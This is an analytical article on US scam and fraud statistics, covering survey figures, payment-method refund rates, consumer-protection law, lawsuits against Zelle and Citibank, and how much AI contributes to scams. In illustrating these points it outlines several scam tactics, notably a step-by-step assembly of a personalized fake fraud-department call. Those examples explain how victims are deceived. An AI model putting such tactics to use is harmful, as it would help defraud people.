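Pew's much-quoted 73% doesn't belong in the table because it is the share of adults who had experienced at least one of six types of scam or attack, whether or not they lost money. The most common type, at 48%, was a hacker making fraudulent charges on a credit or debit card. That can happen to someone who has never answered a scam message, and banks often cancel the charge. In the past year, 32% had experienced at least one of the six types.

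Gallup's definition is narrower in that it requires deception, so it leaves out card skimming and identity theft unless the criminal tricked the victim personally. But it also covers scams that aren't digital. One person Gallup interviewed had lost money to a fake secret-shopper job offered by mail.

The Aspen Institute's financial security program notes that national household surveys often group fraud and scams together (Aspen FSP, 2026). The distinction matters for prevention because a warning about suspicious callers can't help someone whose card number leaked from a shop's database.

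Gallup's two figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. If 6% of adults chosen at random were scammed every year, the share with at least one scam in their past would reach 24% in less than five years:

$$1 - 0.94^{n} = 0.24 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx 4.4$$

The lifetime figure is lower than the yearly figure would suggest, given how long most people have been adults. This is partly because some people were scammed repeatedly (10% of adults said it had happened more than once). Scams may also have become more common recently. Faulty memory probably explains the rest. People forget some scams, which lowers the lifetime figure, and remember some old ones as recent, which raises the yearly figure.

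### Complaints to the FTC and the FBI

The FTC received reports of $16 billion in losses in 2025, according to Gallup. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, or IC3, counted $16.6 billion for 2024, which Gottfried and colleagues describe as a record. The two totals cover different years, and adding them would count some losses twice because a person can complain to both agencies. IC3 also takes complaints from businesses, whose losses wouldn't appear in a survey of individuals.

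Gallup estimates that adults lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025, more than four times the FTC's total, mainly because few victims contact the federal government. Gallup found that victims reported 79% of scams to someone, usually a bank (55%) or a payment app (25%), but only 13% to the FTC or federal law enforcement. Of those who didn't report a scam at all, 75% thought reporting wouldn't get their money back and 58% weren't sure where to report it. Pew found that 26% of people who had lost money told law enforcement, a category that includes local police.

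Victims report large losses more often:

| Amount lost | Share reported to the FTC or federal law enforcement |
|---|---|
| Under $125 | 3% |
| $125 to $1,999 | 11% |
| $2,000 or more | 20% |

Large losses make up most of the money, so the agencies should hear about a larger share of the dollars than of the scams. If they heard about 20% of the dollars, that would be about $14 billion, close to the $16 billion the FTC recorded. This check is rough, because the FTC also accepts complaints about things Gallup wouldn't call a scam, but it suggests that under-reporting alone could explain most of the gap between the two totals.

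The $68 billion estimate is quite uncertain. It is based only on respondents who were themselves the victims of a scam, about 6% of the sample, or some 300 people. Each of Gallup's 5,173 respondents represents about 50,000 adults, so adding or removing one person who lost $50,000 would change the national total by around $2.6 billion.

Losses in the millions are so rare that a survey of this size will usually miss them, while a complaint database will include any that victims report. Gallup also asked only about the most expensive scam in each household, so its total is too low if people lost money more than once. The total would be too high if people mistakenly included scams from earlier years.

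Losses reported to the FTC rose by more than a quarter in 2025, from $12.5 billion in 2024. This could be because scammers took more money, more victims filed complaints, or both. So few victims report their losses that a modest change in their willingness to report would change the total by billions of dollars. For example, if the share of lost money that people report rose from 20% to 25%, the total would rise by a quarter even if scammers took the same amount.

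## Why getting money back depended on the payment method

Of the victims who paid a scammer by credit card, 61% got their money back, compared with 15% of those who used a peer-to-peer service such as Zelle or Venmo and 5% of those who paid in cryptocurrency. Across all payment methods, about 41% of victims got their money back, since 17% of adults had lost money and 7% had recovered it.

| Payment method | Recovered their money | Main way to get it back |
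|---|---|---|
| Credit card | 61% | Chargeback, with federal law behind it |
| Debit card | 45% | Chargeback under the card network's rules |
| Check | 43% | Stop order before the check clears, or a forgery claim |
| Bank transfer | 37% | Varies by type of transfer, hardest for wires |
| Digital wallet | 32% | Same as for the card or account behind the wallet |
| Cash | 32% | None, unless someone hands it back |
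| Prepaid or gift card | 19% | Freeze on whatever is left on the card |
| Peer-to-peer service | 15% | Refund if someone else sent the payment |
| EBT card (government benefits) | 13% | Little, as federal payment law mostly excludes these cards |
| Cryptocurrency | 5% | Freeze, if the money reaches a cooperative exchange |

These Consumer Reports rates are for each victim's most recent scam. Victims who paid by credit card were significantly more likely to get money back than those who used most other methods, including debit cards and bank transfers. Small differences between methods further down the table mean little.

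The 32% recovery rate for cash is strange, because no company can reverse a cash payment. Some of those victims may have got a refund from the seller, and others may have misremembered how they paid. The rate was 60% for victims who didn't recall their payment method, almost the same as for credit cards. Perhaps many of them paid by card, got a quick refund and forgot the details.

### A $235 purchase by credit card

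Suppose someone uses a credit card to buy a jacket from a fake online shop for $235, the median loss in the survey. The buyer's bank (the issuer) sends the money through a network such as Visa to the shop's bank (the acquirer). The issuer then adds $235 to the buyer's next bill, so at this point the scammer has the issuer's money and the buyer hasn't paid anything yet.

When the jacket doesn't arrive, the buyer can ask for a chargeback, which is a reversal of the card payment:

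1. The buyer tells the issuer that the jacket never came and that the shop doesn't answer. Many issuers credit the $235 provisionally at this stage.
2. The issuer files a dispute through the network, with a code for the reason, in this case non-delivery. The networks generally allow about 120 days from the expected delivery date.
3. The network takes $235 from the acquirer, which takes it from the shop's account.
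4. The shop can contest the dispute with evidence such as a delivery record. If it doesn't, the buyer keeps the refund.
5. If the two banks still disagree, the network decides which of them pays.

If the scammer has emptied the account and disappeared, the acquirer normally bears the loss. Acquirers therefore have a reason to check who their merchants are, hold back some of a new merchant's revenue and drop merchants that attract too many disputes.

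Federal law gives the buyer rights beyond the network's rules. The Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974 treats goods that never arrive and charges the cardholder didn't make as billing errors. The buyer has 60 days from the first statement showing the charge to send the issuer a written notice. The issuer then has two billing cycles, and at most 90 days, to resolve the dispute. Meanwhile, the buyer can withhold the $235, and the issuer can't report it as overdue. If a thief uses the card, the cardholder is liable for at most $50, which the big networks waive.

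The law protects buyers less when something does arrive. A buyer who accepts a jacket and later finds it is counterfeit can't easily dispute the charge as a billing error, although the card networks' own rules cover counterfeits. Some fake shops exploit this by mailing a trinket, which gives them a real tracking number to show the bank.

Tricks like this may be one reason the recovery rate was only 61%. Other victims presumably missed the deadline or never asked for their money back. By contrast, Security.org's *61 Million Americans Faced Credit Card Fraud in the Last Year* reports that 96% of surveyed card-fraud victims had the charges reversed. Security.org is a commercial site, but the figure is plausible because a cardholder who never made the purchase has a much simpler case than one who made it and regrets it.

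### The same $235 by Zelle

If the seller instead asks for payment through Zelle, which moves money directly between bank accounts, the $235 arrives within minutes, and the scammer can immediately withdraw it or send it on. There is no merchant's bank or reserve fund to cover a refund.

When the buyer complains, the bank will want to know who sent the payment, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its implementing rules, Regulation E, mainly protect consumers from unauthorized transfers. The act and rules cover peer-to-peer payments and debit cards. *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, guidance from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), defines an unauthorized transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates without authority and that brings the consumer no benefit.

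The buyer pressed "send", so the payment was authorized, even though the seller lied about the jacket. Regulation E also requires banks to fix incorrect transfers, but this one sent the right amount to the intended account. The buyer's bank can ask the recipient's bank to return any remaining money, but there may be none. This kind of scam, in which the victim is tricked into making the payment, is usually called authorized payment fraud.

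Zelle's own rules don't cover fake purchases either, although since 2023 they have required banks to refund victims of some impersonation scams, such as those in which the caller claims to be from their bank. Venmo does protect some purchases if the buyer marks the payment as being for goods and services. The seller pays a fee on those payments, which gives scammers an excuse to ask the buyer to mark the payment as one to a friend instead.

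The outcome would be different if the scammer had sent the money. Suppose a caller pretends to be from the buyer's bank, persuades the buyer to read out a confirmation code, and uses it to send $235 through Zelle. According to the CFPB, this is an unauthorized transfer, because a consumer who is tricked into sharing a code hasn't authorized the caller to use it. Consumers keep their protection against unauthorized transfers even if they were careless, for example by writing a PIN on their debit card, and a bank can't remove that protection through its terms of service.

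A customer who promptly reports a single unauthorized transfer can lose at most $50. The limit rises to $500 if the customer waits more than two business days after learning of the theft and more money goes missing as a result. There is no limit on transfers that happen more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the first theft, if an earlier report would have prevented them. Before the bank can charge the customer anything, it must also meet some conditions, such as having told the customer about the liability rules and whom to contact, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* explains.

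The bank therefore bears most of the loss when a scammer persuades a customer to read out a code, but the customer bears all of it when persuaded to press "send", even though the customer may have been equally deceived in both cases.

If the survey's recovery rates applied to the jacket, the average loss after any refund would be

$$235 \times (1 - 0.61) \approx \$92$$

by credit card and

$$235 \times (1 - 0.15) \approx \$200$$

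by peer-to-peer service. Those rates come from all kinds of scams, though, and the gap for fake purchases alone could be larger or smaller.

### Why other payments are easier or harder to reverse

Debit card payments go through the same networks as credit card payments, so a buyer can usually dispute a missing jacket in the same way. But the federal right to dispute undelivered goods applies only to credit. The money also leaves the buyer's checking account immediately, which can make it hard to pay rent or bills even if the bank later returns it.

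Until a check clears, the person who wrote it can order the bank to stop payment. If a thief forges the signature, the bank generally has to return the money, provided the customer reports the forgery soon enough. Neither protection helps a victim who wrote the check willingly and noticed the scam a month later.

"Bank transfer" covers payments that follow different rules. When a company pulls money from an account without permission, the customer normally has 60 days to get the bank to return it. Wires are much harder to reverse. Once the recipient's bank has accepted one, the sender's bank can ask for the money back but can't take it.

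Gift cards are popular with scammers because anyone with the code can spend the money. A victim reads the code over the phone, and the scammer spends or resells it within minutes. The company that issued the card can freeze any remaining balance, but only if the victim calls before the scammer uses it up.

Cryptocurrency payments are the hardest to reverse. A Bitcoin payment is an entry in a ledger that thousands of computers maintain together, and no company can cancel it. Once the payment is in the ledger, only someone with the recipient's secret key can move the coins. The victim's best hope is that the scammer sends the coins to an exchange that will freeze the account when the police ask.

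Payments that can't be reversed also have benefits. A landlord who receives rent through Zelle doesn't have to worry that the tenant will take it back next month, and neither pays a fee. Merchants pay fees on every card sale, which help cover the cost of disputes. Giving peer-to-peer users the protection that card users have would cost money, and it isn't obvious who should pay.

### What regulators and courts are doing

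The CFPB has mostly been cutting back on enforcement and regulation. In December 2024 it sued Early Warning Services, which operates Zelle, and three of its owner banks, but it dropped the case in March 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that by then the Trump administration had fired the agency's leader and halted nearly all its work. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases 2026 Regulatory Agenda Detailing Planned Rulemakings* (2026) describes a continuing shift toward deregulation, with the agency reconsidering existing rules in most agenda items.

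In May 2025, the CFPB also withdrew a proposal to extend the Electronic Fund Transfer Act to newer forms of payment such as stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies that track the value of a currency like the dollar (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). The platforms it covered would have had to investigate errors within set deadlines and observe the $50 and $500 limits, according to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website. This would have helped people whose accounts were hacked, but it would have done little for someone who sent cryptocurrency to a fake investment adviser, because the victim authorized that payment.

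In the proposal published in the Federal Register, the CFPB wrote that Congress passed the 1978 law partly to give the payments industry appropriate incentives to guard against errors and fraud. That reasoning seems at least as strong for authorized payments. A customer sending a large sum can't see that the receiving account is a week old and has just received five similar payments. The bank can, but it has less reason to check if it doesn't owe a refund.

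#### New York's case against Zelle

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued Early Warning Services in August 2025 on many of the same facts as the CFPB had. She alleges that the company knew for years that criminals were exploiting Zelle, didn't adopt available safeguards and advertised the service as safe anyway. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Says Zelle Must Face New York AG's Suit Over 'Rampant' Fraud* (2026), she puts the resulting thefts at more than $1 billion.

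On 20 July 2026, Justice Phaedra Perry-Bond refused to dismiss most of the case. A judge has to assume at this stage that the allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that Zelle broke the law, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *New York Court Refuses to Dismiss Attorney General's Sweeping Fraud Case* (2026) stresses. Zelle plans to appeal.

James relies on New York's general laws against fraud and deceptive business practices, not on the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, so her case doesn't depend on who sent the payment. If she wins, a payment company could be liable for payments its customers authorized, because of how it designed and advertised its service. Cash App's parent company, Block, has already agreed to pay $45 million to settle similar claims by 46 states, according to Law360's *Block To Pay $45M To End State Claims Over Cash App Fraud*. The settlement doesn't change what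 Regulation E requires when a customer complains.

Zelle makes two main arguments in its defense. One is that fraud and scams account for only 0.02% of its transactions, or one in 5,000 (Payment Expert, *Zelle's $1bn fraud lawsuit proceeds*, 2026). But Zelle handles billions of payments a year, and at that rate every billion includes 200,000 fraudulent ones. The figure also doesn't measure how many victims got refunds, as the survey's 15% does.

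The other argument, which Zelle made in its response to the suit, is that James would be offering criminals "guaranteed payouts" and inviting more scams. This has some merit, since people could stage a scam with a friend and claim the money back, and some customers might take less care. But credit cards have the same two problems and have remained in use through decades of chargebacks. A few countries, including Britain, now require refunds for many authorized payments.

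#### New York's case against Citibank

Another suit by James concerns wire transfers that scammers made after getting into Citibank customers' online accounts. Courts have traditionally decided such cases under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of state laws on commercial payments. Mayer Brown's *Second Circuit Poised to Rule on What Law Applies* (2025) explains that the outcome under Article 4A depends on whether the bank had commercially reasonable security procedures and followed them in good faith. If it did, the customer can lose all the stolen money, whereas the Electronic Fund Transfer Act would usually cap the customer's loss.

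The Electronic Fund Transfer Act (EFTA) has an exemption for wire transfers. In January 2025 a federal district court held that the exemption doesn't rule out claims over the debit from the customer's own account, and Citibank appealed. The appeals court heard the case on 6 April 2026, and the judges seemed receptive to Citibank's view that the exemption covers the whole transaction, according to Perera's *Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'* (2026). The case was still undecided when Cozen O'Connor published *Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies* on 4 May 2026.

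A win for New York could greatly help people who lose their savings through a hacked account, but it wouldn't help anyone who was talked into sending a wire themselves.

### How much of the gap the payment method causes

People who pay by different methods have often fallen for different scams, so the survey doesn't show that a victim who paid by Zelle and got nothing back would have had a 61% chance of a refund with a credit card. Fake shops accept credit cards because real shops do. Someone running a fake investment scheme will probably ask for cryptocurrency or a wire, and a caller pretending to be from the IRS may insist on gift cards. The scams also differ in the amounts involved and in how long victims take to notice.

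The mix of authorized and unauthorized payments could matter even more. Victims of a cyberattack count in the survey too, so some of the credit card group may never have paid the scammer at all. Suppose that victims with unauthorized charges recovered their money 96% of the time, as in Security.org's survey, and that those who made the payment themselves did so only 15% of the time, as with peer-to-peer services. The share of unauthorized charges, $u$, that would produce the observed 61% is given by

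$$0.96u + 0.15(1-u) = 0.61 \quad\Rightarrow\quad u \approx 0.57$$

If 57% of the credit card victims had unauthorized charges, credit cards might offer no advantage to people who pay a scammer themselves. That share seems too high, because Consumer Reports and its partners describe this group as people who "paid the scammer" by credit card. If the share was 20%, the recovery rate among the other credit card victims would be about 52%, still more than three times the peer-to-peer rate.

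Chance is less of a concern for the largest gaps. The margin of error for a group of 100 victims is about 13 points, if the design effect for the whole survey also holds for victims. Consumer Reports' chart doesn't show how many people used each method. But even if only 100 had used credit cards and 100 peer-to-peer services, the 46-point gap between them would be about three times its margin of error. The 5% figure for cryptocurrency is less certain, since it would represent only two people if 40 victims had paid that way.

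For fake purchases, the payment method probably caused much of the gap in how often people got their money back. Someone who buys a nonexistent jacket by credit card has a legal right to dispute the charge and a bank that can take the money back, while a Zelle user has neither. The effect is less clear for investment scams or fake IRS calls, where the scammer may not accept credit cards. Consumer Reports could test this by comparing payment methods among people who fell for the same kind of scam, such as a purchase that never arrived.

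### Why older victims recovered more often

Victims aged 60 and over got their money back more often (53%) than victims in the three younger groups (31% to 39%). The survey did not control for payment method, so this difference may exist simply because older victims are more likely to pay by credit card.

Payment choice could explain the whole gap only if older victims strongly favored credit cards. Leaving aside victims who forgot how they paid, credit cards had the highest recovery rate, at 61%, followed by debit cards at 45%. For payment choice alone to bring the older group's rate to 53%, at least half of them would have to have used a credit card, even if all the others used a debit card. Older victims may also check their statements sooner or be more willing to spend time on the phone with their bank.

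Payment methods could also explain some of the gap in recovering money between Black victims (29%) and Hispanic or white victims (46% and 45%). Besides the FTC's finding about complaints from communities of color, ASIS International notes that white Americans used credit cards more. Income is part of this, because higher-income households tend to use credit cards more, according to 6abc's *Texting and message scams surge*, which covered the 2025 report.

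The gap between Black and white victims was not statistically significant with controls, but it probably was without them. If the survey included about 120 Black and 450 white victims, roughly in line with their shares of the population, the 16-point gap before controls would have a margin of error of about 12 points.

The gap still matters to the people affected, even with the controls. If Black victims recover less money because they have lower incomes and so fewer credit cards, controlling for income removes part of the cause from the comparison.

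## How scam attempts reached people and what made them suspicious

Email was the most common starting point for the latest scam attempt people encountered, at 29%. Texts and messaging platforms followed at 18%, then phone calls at 11% and social media at 10%, while 21% of people weren't sure. A year earlier, texts and messaging apps came first at 30%, but the change is only weak evidence that scammers have moved away from texting.

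### Did scam texts become less common?

In both years, Consumer Reports asked only people who had encountered a scam attempt about their latest one. That group grew from 46% of adults in 2025 to 91% in 2026, mostly because the 2026 survey used a new list of scam types. The share of all adults whose latest attempt began with a text or messaging app rose slightly, from 14% to 16%.

| Where the latest attempt began | 2024, of those who had encountered one | 2025, of those who had encountered one | 2026, of those who had encountered one | 2025, of all adults | 2026, of all adults |
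|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text or messaging app | 20% | 30% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Email | 30% | 27% | 29% | 12% | 26% |
| Social media | 23% | 17% | 10% | 8% | 9% |
| Phone call | 9% | 11% | 11% | 5% | 10% |
| Unsure | 9% | 5% | 21% | 2% | 19% |

The larger group explains some of the drop from 30% to 18%, but it would need to be a very unusual group to explain all of it. Suppose the original 46% of adults would have answered in 2026 just as they did in 2025. Then the share of texts among the other 45% would be

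$$\frac{0.18 \times 91 - 0.30 \times 46}{45} \approx 6\%$$

That seems too low given how many scam texts people get, even allowing for the many newly counted people who couldn't remember where the attempt began. Other changes to the questionnaire may have contributed. The April 2025 Consumer Reports toplines show that respondents had just answered questions about messaging apps and social media, which could have brought those channels to mind. The answer options also listed Facebook Messenger under messaging apps, so respondents could reasonably have counted a scam message on Facebook as either messaging or social media. Texts may also have actually lost some share to email. Even then, the number of scam texts could have risen, because a channel's share falls whenever the others grow faster.

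The rise in text scams from 20% to 30% between 2024 and 2025 is more reliable, because Consumer Reports asked the same question of the same kind of group. The increase is about twice the margin of error for the difference. But social media scams fell by six points over the same period, and the two channels combined rose only from 43% to 47%, which could be due to chance. Some of the apparent growth in text scams may be people choosing a different category for similar messages.

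The change was much larger among young adults. Aspen Digital reports that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds whose latest attempt began with a text or messaging app rose from 13% to 40%, while the share in older groups rose by 7 or 8 points. Jason Dorsey, a generational researcher quoted in the 2025 report, attributes this partly to large group chats, where a scammer's unfamiliar number can pass for a friend's. These percentages cover attempts, most of which fail, although Dorsey describes Gen Z as "falling victim" to record levels of text scams.

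### Scams that use personal details

Among people who had encountered a scam attempt, 20% said the latest one used their personal details. The share was 32% when the attempt began with a phone call. About 470 respondents said their latest attempt began by phone, so the 32% has a margin of error of about 6 points, and the difference between calls and other channels is too large to be chance.

Still, most personalized scams began some other way. Calls made up only 11% of the latest attempts, so personalized calls were about 3.5% of the total:

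$$0.32 \times 0.11 \approx 0.035$$

That is less than a fifth of the 20% that were personalized. The rate for all other channels combined was between 18% and 19%.

Calls may be more personalized because a human caller can talk to only one person at a time, and so has more reason to research the target first than someone emailing a million people for almost nothing. This may partly change as AI makes personalization easier. CBS News cites experts who say AI is lowering the barrier to scams that used to be expensive or laborious.

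The 20% figure probably overstates how common personalized attempts are. Most adults get scam messages every day, so when a survey asks about the latest attempt, they may instead describe the last one they remember. A caller who knew their address is easier to remember than another fake toll notice.

People can also mistake coincidence for personalization. If one in five adults is waiting for a package, a fake delivery notice sent to a million random numbers will seem personalized to 200,000 recipients. Conversely, some targets won't realize that a scammer chose them because of their age or bank.

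### How personal data reaches a scammer

Consumer Reports and its partners name the abundance of personal data leaked on the dark web, where criminals trade stolen files, as one reason for the billions lost to scams. Leaks are only one source. Here is how a scammer could put together a call to a man in Ohio:

1. Hackers break into an online shop and copy its customer file. It contains the man's name, email address, phone number and the last four digits of his card. They sell the file to other criminals.
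2. The scammer looks up the phone number on a people-search site. For a few dollars, the site provides his home address, his age and the names of relatives, which it has gathered from public records and from companies that sell data.
3. His public social media posts show that he is on vacation in Florida.
4. The scammer calls, claims to be from the card company's fraud department and asks about a charge in Florida on the card with those four digits. To "cancel" it, the man has to read out the code that has just arrived on his phone.

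This information helps a scammer on the phone sound like the bank, because people tend to assume that only their bank would know such things. It wouldn't let the scammer take money directly. The phone number or email address is especially useful because it lets the scammer match records from different sources to the same person.

The second step often relies on legal sales, which companies usually disclose in their privacy policies. In a May 2026 Consumer Reports survey, 90% of respondents favored a law against selling sensitive personal information, such as health information or a phone's location. Of all respondents, 53% thought companies should never be allowed to sell it, and 37% would allow it only if the customer agreed to that specific use.

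Scammers can also use messages to collect data. Aspen Digital warns that any reply to a scam text, even "STOP", confirms that the number is in use, and the scammer can then sell it in a list of working numbers.

The survey can't show how often the details used in calls like this come from a breach, a data broker or the recipient's own posts, because recipients can't tell.

### Confidence that personal data stays private

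Each year since 2022, Consumer Reports has asked how confident people are that personal data such as their Social Security number, health history and financial information is private and not distributed without their knowledge.

| | June 2022 | May 2023 | May 2024 | May 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very confident | 7% | 10% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Somewhat confident | 45% | 46% | 45% | 40% | 27% |
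| Not too confident | 34% | 31% | 32% | 36% | 39% |
| Not confident at all | 14% | 13% | 15% | 16% | 29% |
| Very or somewhat confident | 52% | 56% | 53% | 48% | 33% |

The publishers give the last figure as 32%, presumably because they added the two answers before rounding. With either figure, the fall in the latest year was about twice the fall over the previous two years and more than four times the margin of error for the difference. Most of the change came from a 13-point rise in the strongest negative answer.

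Consumer Reports already has the data to check whether the questions about companies selling data contributed to the fall in confidence. It showed the four blocks before the cybersecurity section in random order, so about a quarter of respondents saw the block on selling data immediately before that section. If those respondents were much less confident than the rest, the earlier questions affected the result. With around 500 people in that group, a gap of more than about six points would be detectable. A smaller gap wouldn't fully rule out an effect of question order, because the other respondents had also seen the block a few minutes earlier.

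I expect a real decline in confidence to account for much of the 15 points, because confidence was already falling and the change is so large. But people can't see where their data goes, so their confidence could have fallen because of more breaches, more news about breaches, or more scam calls from people who know their name.

### Account takeovers

About three in ten Americans have had at least one online account taken over, and 14% have had a scammer take over and use one of their social media accounts. Consumer Reports asked about account takeovers because criminals often use one person's account to scam others.

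A Facebook account takeover can begin with a phishing message that leads to a fake login page, or with a breach of another site where the owner used the same password. The scammer then changes the password and recovery email address to lock the owner out. Posing as the owner, the scammer can message friends, perhaps claiming to be stranded and to need $200 by Zelle. The message comes from the owner's real account and appears below years of earlier conversation, so the usual advice to check the sender doesn't help. The scammer can also use details from those conversations to personalize further scams.

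An email account can be even more useful to a criminal, because many other services send password-reset links there. The three-in-ten figure also includes takeovers of streaming accounts, which usually do less harm because the intruder may only want to watch films.

In the 2026 survey, 30% of adults reported an account takeover, compared with about 14% in 2025. The 31% reported in 2025 is a share of only the people who said they had encountered an attempt. The true share of all adults could also have been 30% in 2025, but only if takeovers had happened to 29% of the people who said they had never encountered a cyberattack or scam. Some people may well not think of a hijacked streaming account as a cyberattack, and the 2025 question named only social media and email accounts before "another type". Takeovers may also have increased, but the two surveys can't show by how much.

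### Does social media use lead to losses?

Higginbotham writes that social media use "can increase your risk" of falling for a scam. Neither her launch post nor the publishers' summary of key findings gives the size of the difference or the way Consumer Reports measured social media use.

Social media probably causes some losses, because someone who never saw a fake shop's advertisement there couldn't have bought through it. In the 2025 survey, 64% of social media users had received friend requests from strangers in the past 12 months, and 21% had bought something by clicking on an advertisement. Aspen Digital cites FTC research that found social media fraud often involves product advertisements.

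A survey that compares heavier and lighter social media users at one point in time can't show how much of the difference in their losses social media causes. People who spend more time on social media may also shop online more, answer more messages from strangers or take more financial risks. Any of these could lead to losses even if they closed their accounts. Consumer Reports controls for characteristics such as age and income, but its standard list doesn't include online shopping or attitudes to risk. The survey also counts losses from any point in a person's life, so it could include someone who lost money in 2015 and joined Instagram in 2022.

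Researchers could get a clearer answer by paying a random half of participants to stay off social media for a year and then comparing the two groups' losses. The experiment would have to be very large, and therefore expensive, because few people lose money to scams in any one year. If 6% of the control group lost money, as in Gallup's survey for 2025, and leaving social media cut that to 5%, the researchers would need about 8,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

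### What made people suspicious

Consumer Reports also asked people what had made them suspicious during a scam attempt and led them to back out, but neither Higginbotham's post nor the key findings list the warning signs or how common each was.

Answers to this kind of question are more useful for learning what people notice than for working out which signs protect them. Suppose 60% of those who withdrew mentioned pressure to act immediately, but 60% of victims had also noticed it and paid anyway. Noticing the pressure may then not have helped much. A good warning sign also has to be rare in genuine messages, and a bank's real fraud alert can be urgent too.

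Some signs also expose only careless scammers. A greeting like "Dear customer" gives away a mass mailing, but a personalized scam uses the recipient's name, and AI can correct spelling mistakes. People who have learned to look for these signs may trust a message more when it lacks them.

### Confidence compared with a test

A study from the FINRA Investor Education Foundation, which belongs to the body that oversees US brokerage firms, suggests that people's judgments of their own vigilance are unreliable. *Confident you can detect financial fraud?* (Fontes, Valdes and colleagues, 2026) reports that 71% of adults were confident they could spot fraud, yet 63% said they would definitely or probably invest in an opportunity with several warning signs.

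The team surveyed 1,004 adults from a probability panel from 5 to 8 September 2025. The margin of error was 3.5 points, though the cumulative response rate was only 2.3%, well below NORC's usual range. The investment question came first, before any mention of fraud. It described an opportunity with a guaranteed, risk-free return of 25% a year for five years, which would turn $1,000 into about $3,050. No legitimate investment can promise that, but 21% said they would definitely invest and 42% said they probably would.

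At least 34% of adults must have been both confident and willing to invest, since

$$71\% + 63\% - 100\% = 34\%$$

The study's summary describes the 71% as confident that they could spot investment fraud, but the question was about identifying any "financial fraud or scam" before it cost them money. This makes the comparison less direct than it looks, because someone could be good at recognizing fake bank calls but bad at judging investments.

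The investment question is also a poor measure of who would actually lose money. Respondents had no seller to look up and no money at stake, and some may have accepted the premise and answered whether they would like a guaranteed 25%. The results by income suggest that something like this happened:

| Household income | Would invest | Lost money to fraud in the past year |
|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 58% | 19% |
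| $100,000 or more | 74% | 10% |

The richer group did worse on the question but reported losing money about half as often. Investors were also more willing than non-investors to take the offer (72% vs. 52%). The question probably measures interest in investing as well as the ability to recognize fraud, so Fontes and colleagues overstate the result when they claim that nearly two-thirds "would likely lose money" to such a scheme. In the whole sample, 14% said they had definitely or probably lost money to fraud in the past year.

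Most people didn't reject a promise of a risk-free 25% annual return, which should put off anyone who knows the warning signs of investment fraud. Confidence was also a poor guide to who would reject it. Women were less confident than men (66% compared with 75%) but did no worse on the investment question.

Losing money seems to reduce confidence. Among people who had lost money in the past year, 42% were confident they could spot fraud, compared with 76% of everyone else. Many of the victims were probably confident too before they lost money. It's possible instead, though it seems less likely, that less confident people are easier to deceive.

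## What AI changes in scams, and how much fraud it accounts for

The survey's published key findings don't measure how many scams used AI or how many succeeded because of it. CBS News still opened its story on the survey by saying that digital fraud is "skyrocketing due to artificial intelligence," and credited the claim to new research. Better evidence comes from experiments on how people respond to AI-written messages and cloned voices, and from complaints to the FBI.

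### What the survey asked about AI

The list of scam types behind the 91% figure has no item about AI, so a scam that used AI would count under whatever type it resembled. For example, a voicemail in a cloned voice (AI-generated speech that sounds like a particular person) would count as a scammer pretending to be someone the respondent knows, and so would an ordinary text that begins "Hi Grandma, this is my new number".

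The report mentions AI in a comment by Craig Newmark, the founder of craigslist and the online safety campaign Take9, who writes that scams are "rapidly evolving thanks to AI" but gives no figures. Consumer Reports and its partners also introduce their finding on personalized scams with "in an era of data breaches and AI tools". But the finding is only that some attempts used the target's personal details, which a scammer could have gathered with AI, bought, or copied from Facebook by hand. Higginbotham's launch post doesn't mention AI.

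The CBS headline nevertheless presents "AI fuels fraud" as a Consumer Reports finding. The experts who spoke to CBS said only that AI makes some laborious scams cheaper to carry out. Scripps News said the survey exposed why AI is making fraud harder to spot.

In its coverage of the 2024 survey, Axios wrote that new AI tools were already making scams easier to believe. AI improved greatly over the following year, but the share of adults who told Consumer Reports they had lost money stayed at 9%. This is only weak evidence against AI having a large effect on scam losses, because the question covered people's whole lives and the answers therefore change slowly. The 17% in the 2026 survey is also weak evidence about AI, because it includes people who lost money as long ago as 2010.

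The 2025 survey did ask about one AI method, deepfake video. A deepfake is video, images or audio made or altered with AI to show a person doing or saying something they didn't. According to Security Management, 3% of people who had encountered an attempt chose deepfake video from the list of methods, which is about 30 respondents, or 1.4% of all adults. The share of scams that use AI could be far higher, since most uses of AI don't involve video and people who believed a deepfake wouldn't have ticked the box.

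Other surveys don't show a surge in attempts either. F-Secure's *US Scam Intelligence and Impacts Report 2026* (2026) found that 69% of 1,000 US consumers encountered scam attempts at least monthly, compared with 68% a year earlier, although 37% believed attempts had increased. As a security company, F-Secure has no obvious reason to play down the threat. Losses reported to federal agencies did rise by about a quarter in 2025, which gives "skyrocketing" some basis, but these figures don't show what caused the rise.

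Some coverage appears to have presented general fraud figures as figures for AI scams. Han (2026), in *Experts warn of scams powered by AI*, reported that up to 73% of US adults had experienced an online scam or attack "involving AI", at a cost of more than $12 billion in a year. The percentage matches a Pew Research Center (2025) figure that covers credit card fraud, ransomware, online shopping scams and the like, with or without AI. The dollar figure is close to the $12.5 billion that the FTC recorded for all fraud in 2024. If these were the sources, the story treated all online scams as involving AI.

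### Where AI helps a scammer

Fake investments cost victims more than any other type of crime reported to IC3, the FBI's complaint center. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes the typical scheme. A stranger makes contact by text, social media, an advertisement or a dating app, then moves the conversation to a messaging platform. The victim sends cryptocurrency to a fake trading site and sees fake profits there, which encourage larger payments. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the scammers demand taxes and fees, then disappear.

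Suppose the target is a retired teacher with $50,000 in savings. AI could help the scammer at most stages, but not equally.

#### Choosing the target

A scammer might need half an hour to read the teacher's public posts and work out that she lives alone, has just retired and worries about money. AI can summarize the same posts in seconds for next to nothing. It still needs the posts, and the leaked and purchased records that scammers combine with them were available before the current AI tools. Many scams involve no such research, and the scammer contacts everyone on a list of phone numbers.

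Easier research should matter most for email and text scams, which are personalized less often than calls. If preparation takes very little time or money, a scammer has little reason to send generic messages.

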